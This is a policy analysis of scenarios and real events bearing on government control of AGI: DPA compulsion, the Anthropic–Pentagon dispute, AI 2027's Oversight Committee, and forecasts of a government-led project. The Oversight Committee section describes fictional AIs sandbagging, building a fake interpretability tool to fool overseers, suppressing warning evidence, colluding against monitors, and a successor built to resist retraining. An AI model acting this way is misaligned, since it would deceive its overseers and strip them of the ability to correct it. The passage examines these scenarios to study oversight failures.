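In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the five labs together give up 30% of the world's AI computing power to OpenBrain. If each gave up the same amount, one refusal would leave OpenBrain with 44% instead of 50%. If the lab that refused had been due to supply half of that 30%, OpenBrain would have 35%.

OpenBrain could manage with 44%. The bigger problem is that the lab that refused would still have an AGI project, while OpenBrain had slowed its own. The other four might then ask why they should close theirs. Even if each lab had an independent 90% chance of cooperating, the chance that all five would cooperate would be only 59% (0.9^5). In practice each leader would watch the others, so they might well all agree or all refuse.

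Because defying a DPA order is a crime, a lab that objected would most likely comply under protest and immediately ask a judge for a temporary restraining order. Rozenshtein notes that courts can sometimes grant these within days. The judge would have to decide quickly whether the lab or the country stood to lose more. The lab could argue that its researchers would leave as soon as the project closed, and that no later payment could rebuild the team. The government could argue that China would use any delay to catch up. If the judge let the order stand, the computing power would move while the case continued.

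The right to compensation also makes it less risky for a lab to sue. Suppose, using invented figures, that a lab values its AGI project and computing power at $500 billion and the government offers $300 billion. If the lab sues and loses, it should still get close to $300 billion, minus legal costs and any other losses from the fight. If those come to $10 billion, a 5% chance of winning the extra $200 billion is enough to break even (0.05 × $200 billion). A lab's leaders might therefore sue even if they expected to lose. Their cooperation in AI 2027 has to rest on some other motive, such as fear of Agent-4, patriotism, or fear of what else the President could do to their company.

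The DPA would be useful even if all five companies cooperated. Companies that close projects and give up datacenters would break contracts with customers, and the DPA protects them from liability for acts that result from complying with an order under it. It also gives companies a defense against antitrust claims when they work together under an approved voluntary agreement. Congress exempted both provisions from the act's expiry date. AI 2027's plan therefore looks more realistic as a settlement that the President organizes under the threat of compulsion than as a seizure.

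### The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

The closest real test of such a threat came in 2026. Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models on classified government networks, and it had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon had been using Anthropic's model, Claude, since March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. In September 2025, the Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those barring mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

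The Pentagon had accepted those limits when it signed the contract. But in January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all Pentagon AI contracts include "any lawful use" terms within 180 days. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him until that Friday to agree. Officials threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk and to invoke the DPA so that the military could use Claude anyway, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026).

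Rozenshtein pointed out that these threats were hard to reconcile because the government would be calling Claude both a danger to the military and essential to it. Senator Elizabeth Warren said Congress had not passed the DPA to give officials "tools to extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Amodei refused the demand, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede to" it, NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reported.

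The government stopped buying from Anthropic instead of carrying out the DPA threat. On February 27 President Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On March 3 Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk". The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

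Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defense procurement statute (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | August 27: for Anthropic | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| What counts as a risk | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", which did not describe Anthropic | Anyone who might "manipulate" a product, whatever the motive |
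| Free speech | The Pentagon violated Anthropic's rights | The Pentagon acted over a contract, not over Anthropic's public statements |

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude by training it not to do certain tasks. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that on this reading the government could blacklist any contractor for enforcing lawful restrictions the government disliked. The National Law Review added that even ordinary software updates could count as a supply-chain risk.

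On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full court. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that had favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not announced a decision by early December, so the exclusion under the 2018 law stood.

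### Compulsion as a bargaining threat

Rozenshtein argued in February that Hegseth didn't have to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change Anthropic's behavior. Anthropic kept both limits despite the threat. It may have done so partly because the contract was tiny next to its valuation, which had reportedly passed $900 billion by September. The exclusion could still cost Anthropic much more than the contract, since some contractors may drop Claude entirely to be safe.

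The threat may have mattered more to Anthropic's competitors, who could see the consequences of refusing. But several had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work before the ultimatum became public, so they may have agreed for commercial reasons.

Hegseth could turn to other suppliers, but the President in AI 2027 couldn't do that if a lab refused him, because he wants the lab's datacenters and canceling its contracts wouldn't get them. He would have to use the power that Hegseth only threatened to use, with much less legal precedent behind him. The D.C. Circuit ruling would help him a little, since it shows that judges may defer to the executive's claims of urgency. But it concerned what the government may refuse to buy, so it offers little support for forcing a company to give something up.

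### Whether a month is enough

The speed of the consolidation is open to criticism even if the law permits it. The government reacts slowly for most of AI 2027, then closes five AGI projects and more than doubles OpenBrain's computing power in a single month. Real cases suggest that officials can issue orders this quickly but take far longer to carry them out or defend them.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
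| From Hegseth's ultimatum to the formal exclusion of Anthropic | 7 days |
| From Truman's seizure of the mills to the Supreme Court's ruling | 55 days |
| Time allowed for removing Anthropic's products from Pentagon systems | 180 days |
| From the formal exclusion of Anthropic to the D.C. Circuit's ruling | 206 days |
| Preparation of a voluntary DPA agreement with munitions makers | About 9 months |

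The munitions agreement shows the delay most clearly, because the companies were not resisting and the country was fighting Iran. According to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*, an assistant defense secretary had been working on the agreement since about September 2025, but the President did not invoke the DPA for it until June 2026.

OpenBrain could get access to the computing power fairly quickly, since the chips can stay where they are. Making good use of them would take longer. Google, for example, trains models on chips of its own design, so OpenBrain would have to adapt software written for other hardware. The datacenters also need their staff, who can quit. By November 2027 OpenBrain's AIs could do much of the software work, but they couldn't negotiate away union contracts or customer lawsuits.

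Emergencies have shortened such delays before, which supports AI 2027's timing. On March 27, 2020, President Trump used the DPA to order General Motors to make ventilators, and the company shipped the first ones about three weeks later. Truman's seizure of the mills took effect within hours. A district judge ruled against him three weeks later, but an appeals court let the government keep them until the Supreme Court decided. The White House in AI 2027 has also had a plan for taking datacenters since August, so its lawyers have had about three months to prepare.

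These examples are better evidence that the government can issue an order quickly than that it can quickly complete a transfer from unwilling owners. General Motors had already begun work on ventilators with a medical company before Trump's order. In the steel case, the same managers kept running the mills, and nobody had to move anything. The one-month timeline in AI 2027 is therefore plausible if all five labs agree, but optimistic if any of them resists.

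A fast seizure could also decide the race between the labs before the courts ruled on it. Truman returned the steel mills to their owners on the day he lost in court. A court could order the return of datacenters too, but it couldn't undo the research done on them in the meantime. If OpenBrain used a rival's datacenters for 55 days, as long as Truman held the mills, it would make about 18 months of ordinary algorithmic progress, even at a progress multiplier of only 10x.

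## The Oversight Committee in AI 2027

In AI 2027, the White House gains a say in how OpenBrain runs its research in October 2027, through the Oversight Committee, a joint body of company leaders and government officials. The story splits into two endings at the committee's first big decision. In the slowdown ending, the President closes OpenBrain's rivals in November 2027.

### How the committee arises

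After the *New York Times* publishes the leaked memo about Agent-4, three worries lead the White House to tighten its control. Officials fear that the model is misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers did not intend. They also fear that OpenBrain has become too powerful and may not share the aims of the United States. Finally, they worry about jobs. By then AI does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, though unemployment has risen by only one percentage point in a year.

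Putting officials on the committee gives the government some power over a private company. It reduces the danger from a misaligned model only if the members can judge the technical evidence, and it does nothing for people who have lost their jobs.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the White House creates the Oversight Committee without a new law, by amending OpenBrain's existing contract with the Defense Department. Several government employees join the company's leaders on this management committee. OpenBrain signs because its leaders want to keep the President's favor. The White House also considers replacing the CEO with someone it trusts, but backs down after employees protest. It then tells the public that OpenBrain used to be out of control and now has proper oversight.

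That announcement exaggerates the change, since the people who ran the company before still help run it. The employees' success is a little surprising, since AIs do nearly all of OpenBrain's research by then. But the White House may still need the few people who can check the AIs' work, and it has just seen how much damage one leak can do. Staff at a real lab had this kind of power in November 2023, when nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit and its board reinstated the chief executive it had just fired.

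### The decision about Agent-4

OpenBrain's worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that the model makes years of progress in weeks, that the whole project depends on it, and that AIs could take over if the company keeps trusting it.

The team's evidence is suggestive but incomplete. When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better on some safety research, as if Agent-4 had been holding back. Probes that read its internal activity show it thinking about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to. The team has also built deliberately misaligned models and found that OpenBrain's methods would probably miss a scheming model. However, the probes give false alarms, and the experiments with other models can't show that Agent-4 itself is scheming.

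Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the Chinese lab, is only two months behind. They think a slowdown would give up America's lead unless the government attacked the Chinese project or negotiated a treaty at the last minute. The CEO pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while research continues at almost full speed.

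The two sides could agree on the odds that Agent-4 was misaligned and still vote differently. If they put the odds at 20%, for example, a member who wanted proof of danger before stopping would vote to continue, while one who wanted proof of safety before continuing would vote to stop.

The AI Futures Project also points out that the OpenBrain leaders and senior defense officials who make the decision would personally lose a lot of power by slowing down. Adding officials to the committee therefore does little to offset the company's bias, because they also have a reason not to slow down.

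In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. In the slowdown ending, public pressure and their own fears lead members to vote 6–4 to slow down and reassess. In either vote, one member of the majority switching sides would produce a tie, and two would reverse the result. The scenario gives no rule for ties. Under ordinary meeting rules a tied motion fails, so the outcome would depend on whether the motion was to stop using Agent-4 or to keep using it.

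The votes are so close that the result depends heavily on who the ten members are, and AI 2027 names none of them. As a rough illustration, if the members vote independently and each has a 40% chance of voting to slow down, the chance of at least six such votes is about 17%. If each has a 60% chance, it is about 63%. A few different appointments could produce a shift of that size. Even replacing the CEO might have changed the result, if some of the other executives tend to vote with him.

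The AI Futures Project found the race ending more plausible than the slowdown ending, despite the matching votes. But it made the slowdown ending depend on two votes in a closed meeting, which is a much smaller change than an election or a new law.

### If the committee votes to continue

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests, and OpenBrain starts using it internally in November.

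Agent-5 has access to the company's messages and can predict what evidence would make the committee stop it. It prevents that evidence from appearing and quickly produces evidence that makes it look trustworthy. For example, it builds a fake tool for reading a model's thoughts. The tool passes every test that people run on it but falsely reports that the model's thoughts are harmless. Older models are supposed to monitor Agent-5, but Agent-2 and Agent-3 are far less capable, and Agent-4 is working with it.

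The committee is delighted with Agent-5 and gives it more autonomy, but never loses its own formal powers. In mid-2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the people in charge almost always do what it recommends. It has also become a skilled lobbyist in Washington. By this stage, more government seats would not have helped much, and a larger committee would probably have made the same mistake, because every member sees the same false evidence.

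*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) makes this point more generally, arguing that theories of governance assume, usually without saying so, that those who govern and those they govern have comparable minds, and that basic requirements of governance fail when they do not. An official questioning a CEO can often notice an evasion, but no committee member can do this with Agent-5.

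People can oversee experts who know more than they do, for instance by getting a second opinion from another doctor. That works only if the second expert is competent and independent, and no AI available to the committee after November is both. Oversight is more feasible in October, when weaker models and human researchers still manage to catch Agent-4. The committee has a real chance to use its authority then, though perhaps for only a few weeks.

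### If the committee votes to slow down

After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running but locks the shared memory that its copies use to coordinate. It also brings in several dozen outside safety researchers, which gives it five times as much expertise. The researchers question isolated copies of the model about its past research and get contradictory answers, which convinces OpenBrain's leaders to shut Agent-4 down. The company replaces it with Safer-1, a weaker model whose reasoning people can read.

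A vote to slow down is easier to correct than a vote to continue. If the committee had voted to slow down and Agent-4 had turned out to be harmless, OpenBrain would have lost some of its lead but could have started using the model again. After a vote to continue, the committee soon loses any reliable way to find out that it was wrong.

In November the committee grows. The heads of rival labs join the project in return for supporting the consolidation of computing power. The committee now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. It adopts several rules:

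- The full committee must approve any change to the Spec, the document that sets out a model's goals and rules.
- The AIs must put the committee's formal orders above those of individual project leaders, and the leaders' orders above those of anyone else in the project.
- The AIs should not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs.
- All members, along with their staff and AI assistants, can read the logs of everyone's interactions with the models, except for consumers' data.

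These rules make it hard for one member to plot in secret, but they don't prevent a majority from acting together. The approval rule is ambiguous, since "full" could mean a vote of the whole committee or the consent of every member. If a change needed the consent of all twenty members of the largest possible committee, and each independently had a 95% chance of approving it, it would have only a 36% chance of passing (0.95^20). Requiring unanimity would make it hard for a faction to rewrite the Spec in its own favor, but it could also block an urgent safety fix.

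The shared logs may also be too long for committee members to read themselves. By February 2028, 400,000 copies of Safer-3 are thinking at 75 times human speed, which is as much thinking as 30 million people could do. If even a small part of this ends up in the logs, members need AI assistants to search them, so the rule protects members only if those assistants are honest.

### How the committee uses its power in 2028

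Control of superintelligent AI gives the committee influence over far more than OpenBrain. In February 2028, Safer-3 lays out options for dealing with China. The President consults the committee and his advisers but seems to make the final decision on grand strategy himself, and he chooses to try to win the race outright.

The presidential election divides the committee, because Safer-3 could be the best campaign adviser in the world and the members support different candidates. Some argue that the sitting government should be able to ask which policies the public wants. Others reply that the same reasoning applies to every candidate. In March the committee agrees to give both major parties equal access, partly from idealism and partly because a member who objected to unequal access might tell the press. The shared logs prevent anyone from getting campaign advice secretly.

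By September the committee includes the President and several of his allies but few supporters of the opposition. Enough members still vote to keep the election fair. The Vice President is running for President, and when voters ask who controls the AIs, he describes the committee's members as national security experts and technocrats, leaving out the technology executives. His opponent wants Congress to control the AIs, and he answers that Congress would be too slow. The Vice President wins easily in November.

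The administration's candidate has an advantage in the election even though both candidates have equal access to AI advice. The administration decides when to release information, and it can take credit for a popular treaty with China. In May the public also gets a smaller version of Safer-4, the first superintelligent model. This smaller version has secret instructions to improve public feeling about AI, which probably helps the administration's candidate, since the administration promoted AI.

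The American and Chinese AIs design a joint successor, Consensus-1, that must enforce the treaty between the two countries even against later orders or attempts to retrain it. Once Consensus-1 runs on most of both countries' chips, the committee can't simply vote to break the treaty.

AI 2027 doesn't settle what finally happens to the committee. In its notes, the AI Futures Project argues that the committee can't control the AIs forever while mostly leaving democratic politics alone. People would eventually understand how much power the committee has and demand that it give that power up. The members could then surrender control, perhaps first to Congress and later to the public. Or they could use the AIs to undermine democracy, possibly after removing some of their colleagues.

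A divided committee makes the democratic outcome more likely. Members who object to a power grab could warn Congress or the press, and Congress would have real influence if no faction could turn all the AIs against it. But a superintelligent adviser might be able to offer ambitious members a plan for taking power with almost no risk. Others might cling to power because honest AIs could uncover crimes they had committed to gain it. The AI Futures Project expects the main struggle to take place in 2028, though outsiders might still not know two years later who had won.

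The project's short summary calls this part of the story a committee "takeover" but adds that the committee mostly uses its power well. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, describes the race ending as the only realistic one and says the slowdown ending includes "wildly optimistic miracles". Even if the technical miracles happened, people would still rely on the restraint of the committee's ten to twenty powerful members.

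### Who controls the committee

| | Committee of October 2027 | Enlarged committee in the slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| How members get seats | A contract between the government and OpenBrain | A deal between the President and the labs' leaders |
| How members lose seats | No stated rule | No stated rule |
| Sources of information | Briefings by OpenBrain's staff | Outside researchers, shared logs, AI advice |
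| Who might overrule it | The President or OpenBrain, by ending the contract | Unclear, since the President both oversees the project and sits on the committee |
| Legal basis | An amended defense contract | No new statute |

Under the ranges for the enlarged committee, either company executives or government officials could outnumber the other group ten to five. Even an equal split could favor the President, because he can fire most of the officials likely to serve. If ten officials voted with him, he would need only one of ten executives for a majority, and he could probably find one because the executives were competitors until recently.

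It is also unclear what would happen if the President and the committee disagreed. A contract can't take away his constitutional powers, and he could order his subordinates on the committee to vote his way. But the models follow the Spec, which puts the committee's formal orders above any individual leader's. If the committee outvoted the President, he might have the legal authority while the AIs obeyed the committee. This would be especially serious for AIs that controlled weapons, since the Constitution makes him commander in chief.

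Existing law is poorly suited to a committee like the one in AI 2027. Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, people who exercise significant federal authority must be properly appointed officers, and the most senior need Senate confirmation. The executives on the committee would not meet these requirements. The government could argue that they only manage a private company, but then the public would have few rights to information about their decisions. The Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires balanced membership and some openness from committees that advise the government, probably wouldn't cover a committee that makes decisions. Federal conflict-of-interest law would cover most of the officials, but it exempts the President and probably wouldn't apply to the executives.

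If the committee ignored its own rules, OpenBrain or the Defense Department might go to court over the contract, but an ordinary citizen would struggle to show a right to sue. On paper, the committee still has much more power than the voluntary accord of September 2026 gives anyone, because it can vote to take a model out of use.

In the story, speed and secrecy explain why no members of Congress or judges sit on the committee. The constitutional separation of powers is another reason. In 1991 the Supreme Court relied on it to strike down a board of nine members of Congress that could veto decisions about Washington's airports. A judge who voted on Agent-4 could also hardly hear a lawsuit about it afterward. Congress and the courts would normally control such a body from outside, through laws, budgets, subpoenas and rulings, but in AI 2027 they know too little about the committee to use those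 powers in time.

### Lasting power and possible remedies

The AI Futures Project's main concern here is that a small group with total control over superintelligent AIs could take permanent control of everything else. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, but a ruler with a loyal army of AIs would not need them.

The AI Futures Project describes two ways to get an army of loyal AIs. A few insiders could train the AIs to be secretly loyal to them and to pass that loyalty on to their successors, or a President or CEO could openly claim the top place in the AIs' chain of command. Either side might justify this as self-defense. Executives could tell themselves that they had to act before the President made the AIs loyal to him, and the President could tell himself that nobody had elected the CEO. Shared logs reduce the temptation to seize control because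 each side can check what the other is doing.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) warns that, on the current path, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would control superintelligence and face few barriers to permanent authoritarian rule. The Oversight Committee in AI 2027 is only slightly larger, with ten to twenty members.

One remedy is a more independent board, which *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes for an AGI project under direct government control. Congress would create the board and give it binding authority over large training runs and the internal use of new models. Its members would be civilian technical experts. One template is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, no more than three from one party, all nominated by the President and confirmed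 by the Senate.

The proposed board would need a supermajority to approve dangerous steps, such as starting to use a new model internally. In the race ending of AI 2027, six of the ten committee members vote to keep using Agent-4. If OpenBrain had needed a two-thirds majority, the vote would have failed, and the company would have stopped using the model even in that ending.

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, a minority of the board could block a useful model while China caught up. Members would also be hard to find, because few people understand catastrophic AI risks well and many of them work for the labs. The board would judge only technical safety, so it could have stopped Agent-4 but would have had no say over who received campaign advice in 2028. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the concentration of power outside the scope of her proposal.

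She also recommends a special inspector general, a separate team to estimate risk, and a panel outside the usual chain of command to review researchers' objections. In the race ending, the worried researchers have no one to appeal to after they lose the vote. An inspector could have reopened their case or reported it to Congress. But each new person with access could leak secrets or spy for China. After November, inspectors would also need tools that Agent-5 had not helped to build.

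Another approach, suggested by the AI Futures Project, is to train the AIs to obey the law, refuse to help with coups, and stay out of real constitutional disputes. The law would need to change first. If the Spec told AIs to obey the CEO, he could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and this would probably be legal. The project also suggests giving many people access to similar capabilities so that no faction has a large advantage, but sharing the most dangerous capabilities is risky. In July 2027 of the scenario, evaluators find that even Agent-3-mini, with some extra training, can guide amateurs in designing a bioweapon.

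Slower development would give voters and legislators more time to decide who should control the AIs. In Axios' *First look* (2026), AI 2027 co-author Thomas Larsen explained a plan to spread AI development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, with several companies in several countries taking part under a verified deal between the United States and China. His co-author Daniel Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that a safe outcome requires urgent international coordination and transparency.

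Governments would have to track chips, monitor training runs and perhaps restrict research to verify such a deal, and they could abuse those powers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes narrow legal authority, transparency and multilateral control as safeguards. China would also have to agree to the deal. In the race ending, it is willing to do so, but OpenBrain's leaders persuade the President to refuse.

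Most of these remedies would take much longer to set up than the few weeks the White House has in October 2027. The White House could start with a committee based on a contract and ask Congress to replace it with a proper board later. By then, though, the committee's members would control the most powerful AIs, and they might not want to hand them over.

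## Forecasts of a government-led AGI project

In AI 2027, officials end up sharing control of OpenBrain with the company's executives. In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the government to go further and take charge of building superintelligence. He calls this effort The Project and predicts it will be under way by 2027 or 2028. He also thinks it would be the right policy, but says his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive".

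### The argument for The Project

Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence will determine which country has military power, and that private companies can't protect something that important or be trusted to command it. He expects officials to realize this around 2026 or 2027, and the labs to then join a national effort that resembles a defense program.

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, through better hacking, new kinds of drones and new biological weapons. He thinks that a lead of a few months could decide a war, and that AGI belongs in the same category as nuclear weapons, not the internet. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that such nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. One difference is that the atomic bomb had no commercial market, whereas companies were selling AI to millions of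 people before the Pentagon took much interest. New weapons also take years to manufacture, however quickly an AI designs them, so a lead of a few months might matter less than Aschenbrenner expects.

These objections are stronger against The Project as a policy than as a prediction. For the prediction to come true, officials only have to believe that AI will bring a large military advantage, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that some already do.

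Aschenbrenner argues that a company can't handle superintelligence, for three reasons. First, it couldn't keep Chinese spies out without the government's help. Second, safety would require hard decisions on poor evidence. For example, a lab might want to delay a training run for three months because its safety tests look ambiguous, just as intelligence reports show that China has stolen its weights. He expects competing companies to make such decisions badly and regulation to be too slow. Third, a chief executive in sole command of superintelligence could overthrow the government.

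The government could help with security without running a project, as Nevo proposed. It also loses secrets, as the OPM breach showed. Aschenbrenner isn't confident that a government project would handle safety competently, but he thinks the alternative is worse.

Aschenbrenner uses the history of the atomic bomb to predict how officials will come to take AGI seriously. The physicist Leo Szilard saw early that a bomb was possible, but other scientists dismissed the idea until experiments persuaded them. The government acted once most of them agreed. Aschenbrenner expects a similar consensus to form on AGI, perhaps after an AI hacks a critical system by itself or the public learns that Chinese spies have infiltrated a lab. He writes that by 2026 or 2027, people in Washington will be scared and will ask whether they need a Manhattan Project for AGI.

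People who fear AI disagree about what the government should do. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported in November 2026 that Representative Yassamin Ansari wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants the government to take over the companies, but his reason is that he doesn't trust "oligarchs" with a weapon of mass destruction. Both are as alarmed as Aschenbrenner predicted. But Ansari wants to stop the technology that The Project would build, so Aschenbrenner is wrong to call The Project the only plausible response.

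AI researchers could work on the Project without joining the government payroll. Aschenbrenner compares the arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The labs might join the big cloud companies and the government in a joint venture, more or less voluntarily. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay trillions of dollars for chips and power. Companies could later sell civilian versions, as Boeing built the 707 airliner after its work on bombers. He notes that private companies would have a larger role than they do in the nuclear weapons program, where they may build components but never possess a finished weapon.

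One weakness of the comparison with Lockheed Martin is that the government is the main customer for fighter jets, while frontier labs earn nearly all their money from other customers. Merging would mean giving up a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so even a nominally voluntary merger would require a very large payment or a serious threat.

### The prediction in December 2026

The Project had not begun by early December 2026, but Aschenbrenner's forecast allows for it to start as late as the end of 2028. His description of a frightened Washington already fits part of Congress, but it fits the President less well, because he rejected a slowdown in September and chose a voluntary accord with the companies.

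The administration was still following that accord in December. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), lab leaders met Trump's Super Intelligence Force to discuss next steps. The companies, which still decide what to train, promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and they want an independent committee to start reviewing compliance by January 31, 2027.

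In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI, but by 2026 Congress had not funded one.

### The IAPS workshop

Aschenbrenner gives no probability for The Project. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, tried to produce one at a three-hour online workshop, which it described in *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025).

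The workshop's questions were about AIR-10, IAPS's name for the first AI system that makes research on AI algorithms ten times faster. In principle, judges could test for it by comparing ten weeks of work by a team without modern AI with one week of work by a team that has the new system. The judges would not know which team produced which results. IAPS chose this threshold partly because it resembles Aschenbrenner's definition of AGI.

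A project is government-led under the workshop's definition only if the government does both of these things:

- It decides whether and when to start and stop developing the model.
- It acquires the final model and can deploy its own copy as it sees fit.

Under the definition, the government doesn't have to choose the training data or hold the only copy of the model. If a President could halt a company's training run but never did, and the company kept the model, the project would not meet the definition. A law requiring companies to hand over finished models with military uses would not meet it either, because the government would not have controlled their development.

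Participants had to assume that someone in the United States builds AIR-10 by the end of 2035, and then estimate the chance that a government-led project builds and acquires it. The 34% result below therefore applies only if AIR-10 is built in the United States by then. If the chance of that were 70%, for example, the overall chance of a government-led AIR-10 would be about 24%.

IAPS listed 82 candidates, invited 26 and recruited 11. Six were professional forecasters, and the other five were experts on American AI policy with experience at organizations such as the Defense Department, the CIA, an Energy Department laboratory and the public-sector divisions of two AI companies.

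The workshop used the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Participants made private estimates and wrote down their reasons. They then saw each other's answers under pseudonyms, looked at data on 35 past American innovations and discussed their disagreements. Afterward they made final estimates, which IAPS averaged. Unlike some similar methods, IDEA doesn't require the group to agree.

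The average answer was 34%. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. Participants also gave a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer of an ideal forecaster with all the available information. The average range was 11% to 61%.

They also divided the probability among five kinds of project:

| Kind of project | Average probability | A reason for | A reason against |
|---|---|---|---|
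| A consortium of several labs | 14% | The government would not have to pick a winner | Rival companies may work together badly |
| One private lab under a voluntary contract | 9% | The lab would get money and some legal protection | The government would have to pick a winner |
| One government lab from start to finish | 4% | The government could ban private AGI research and hire the researchers | Government labs are far behind in talent and computing power |
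| A private project that the government takes over midway | 4% | A disaster might call for quick action | The public and lobbyists would oppose it |
| One private lab under legal compulsion | 3% | A military rival might make a breakthrough | Labs are already trying to build AIR-10 |

Nationalization and compulsion together make up 7 of the 34 percentage points, so the participants thought that if the government led the project, there was only about a one-in-five chance it would use force to do so. This agrees with Aschenbrenner's view that the labs would join more or less willingly.

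The 4% forecast for nationalization covers only a takeover during the development of AIR-10. If the government seized a company's finished model, the project would not count as government-led. Two participants thought a seizure at that stage was more likely, because they doubted that officials would recognize the importance of a training run before seeing the results.

If a government-led project does build AIR-10, participants gave a 46% chance that the Defense Department or an intelligence agency would control it. Multiplying the two averages gives:

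0.34 × 0.46 ≈ 0.16

An American AIR-10 would thus have about a 16% chance of coming from a project under military or intelligence control, or about 11% by the forecasters' estimates (0.28 × 0.40) and 21% by the policy experts' (0.40 × 0.53). A civilian body such as the Energy Department would lead in about 18% of cases. Four participants expected military control because national security would be the reason for starting the project. Others pointed out that the Energy Department has more supercomputers, and that the military might have to exclude foreign researchers, on whom the leading labs depend.

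### Why participants expected or doubted a government project

Three participants thought that the government would step in if China seemed close to matching or passing the United States. One noted that the government had often led risky technological projects in the past, though less often since the Cold War.

On the other side, four participants thought the government would prefer to support private companies, for instance because it favors free markets or lacks its own expertise. Four thought AIR-10 might arrive within several years, before a slow-moving government could organize a project. Three expected the government to acquire a model only after a company had built one. One participant didn't expect officials to notice: "I expect labs to easily break it without any government attention."

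Aschenbrenner expects officials to act because AI is advancing very fast, but the same speed leaves them less time to build a secure site, pass a budget and merge the labs. He acknowledges that the government might not understand what is happening until an intelligence explosion is under way. In that case, The Project could still happen in 2028, as he predicts, but a private company would already have built AIR-10.

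### How little the discussion changed

Participants' first estimates closely predicted their final ones, accounting for 90% of the variation in them (R² = 0.9). R² can be high even when estimates change a lot, for example if everyone raises theirs by 20 points, but *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports that the changes were fairly small on average. Eight of the eleven participants said that the historical data had led them to raise their estimates.

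Participants also did not become more certain, as the average width of their 90% ranges went from 48.9 percentage points to 50.1. The two with the lowest final estimates widened their fairly narrow initial ranges, one from 2–16% to 0–35% and the other from 0–25% to 1–40%.

Eleven people are enough for a useful average, but a different eleven could easily have averaged several points higher or lower. The 12-point gap between forecasters and policy experts shows how much the choice of people matters. Policy experts know more about how the government works, but they may overestimate how much it will do because they spend their careers on it. Only a few studies provide evidence that such forecasting methods work for questions about events years away.

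### Estimates from Metaculus

The workshop's 34% was much higher than the figure on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. When IAPS wrote its report, Metaculus users gave a 13% chance that a government project would develop the first "transformative AI". That figure probably comes from the Metaculus question *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023), where the probability for a government project was 15% in July 2025. The probabilities for all the options added up to 106%, so a fairer figure is about 14%, which scales the total to 100%.

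The forecast on a similar Metaculus question, *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (2021), has hardly changed. Users put the chance that a government project would develop the first AGI at 10% in October 2024 and 11% in October 2026. The agent incidents, the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic and the new task force apparently had little effect on their estimates.

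The Metaculus figure is much lower, even though differences between the questions should make it higher. The Metaculus AGI question doesn't require the project to be American, and AGI may well arrive after AIR-10, which would give governments more time to act. The historical data may explain some of the gap. With all historical categories weighted equally, the workshop's forecasting tool put the chance of a government-led project at 59%, which probably raised participants' estimates. *Will the US Government Control the First AGI?* separately estimated 30–31% from historical base rates, close to the workshop's figure. People who start from past technologies seem to expect more government control than people who start from today's AI industry, where private companies lead.

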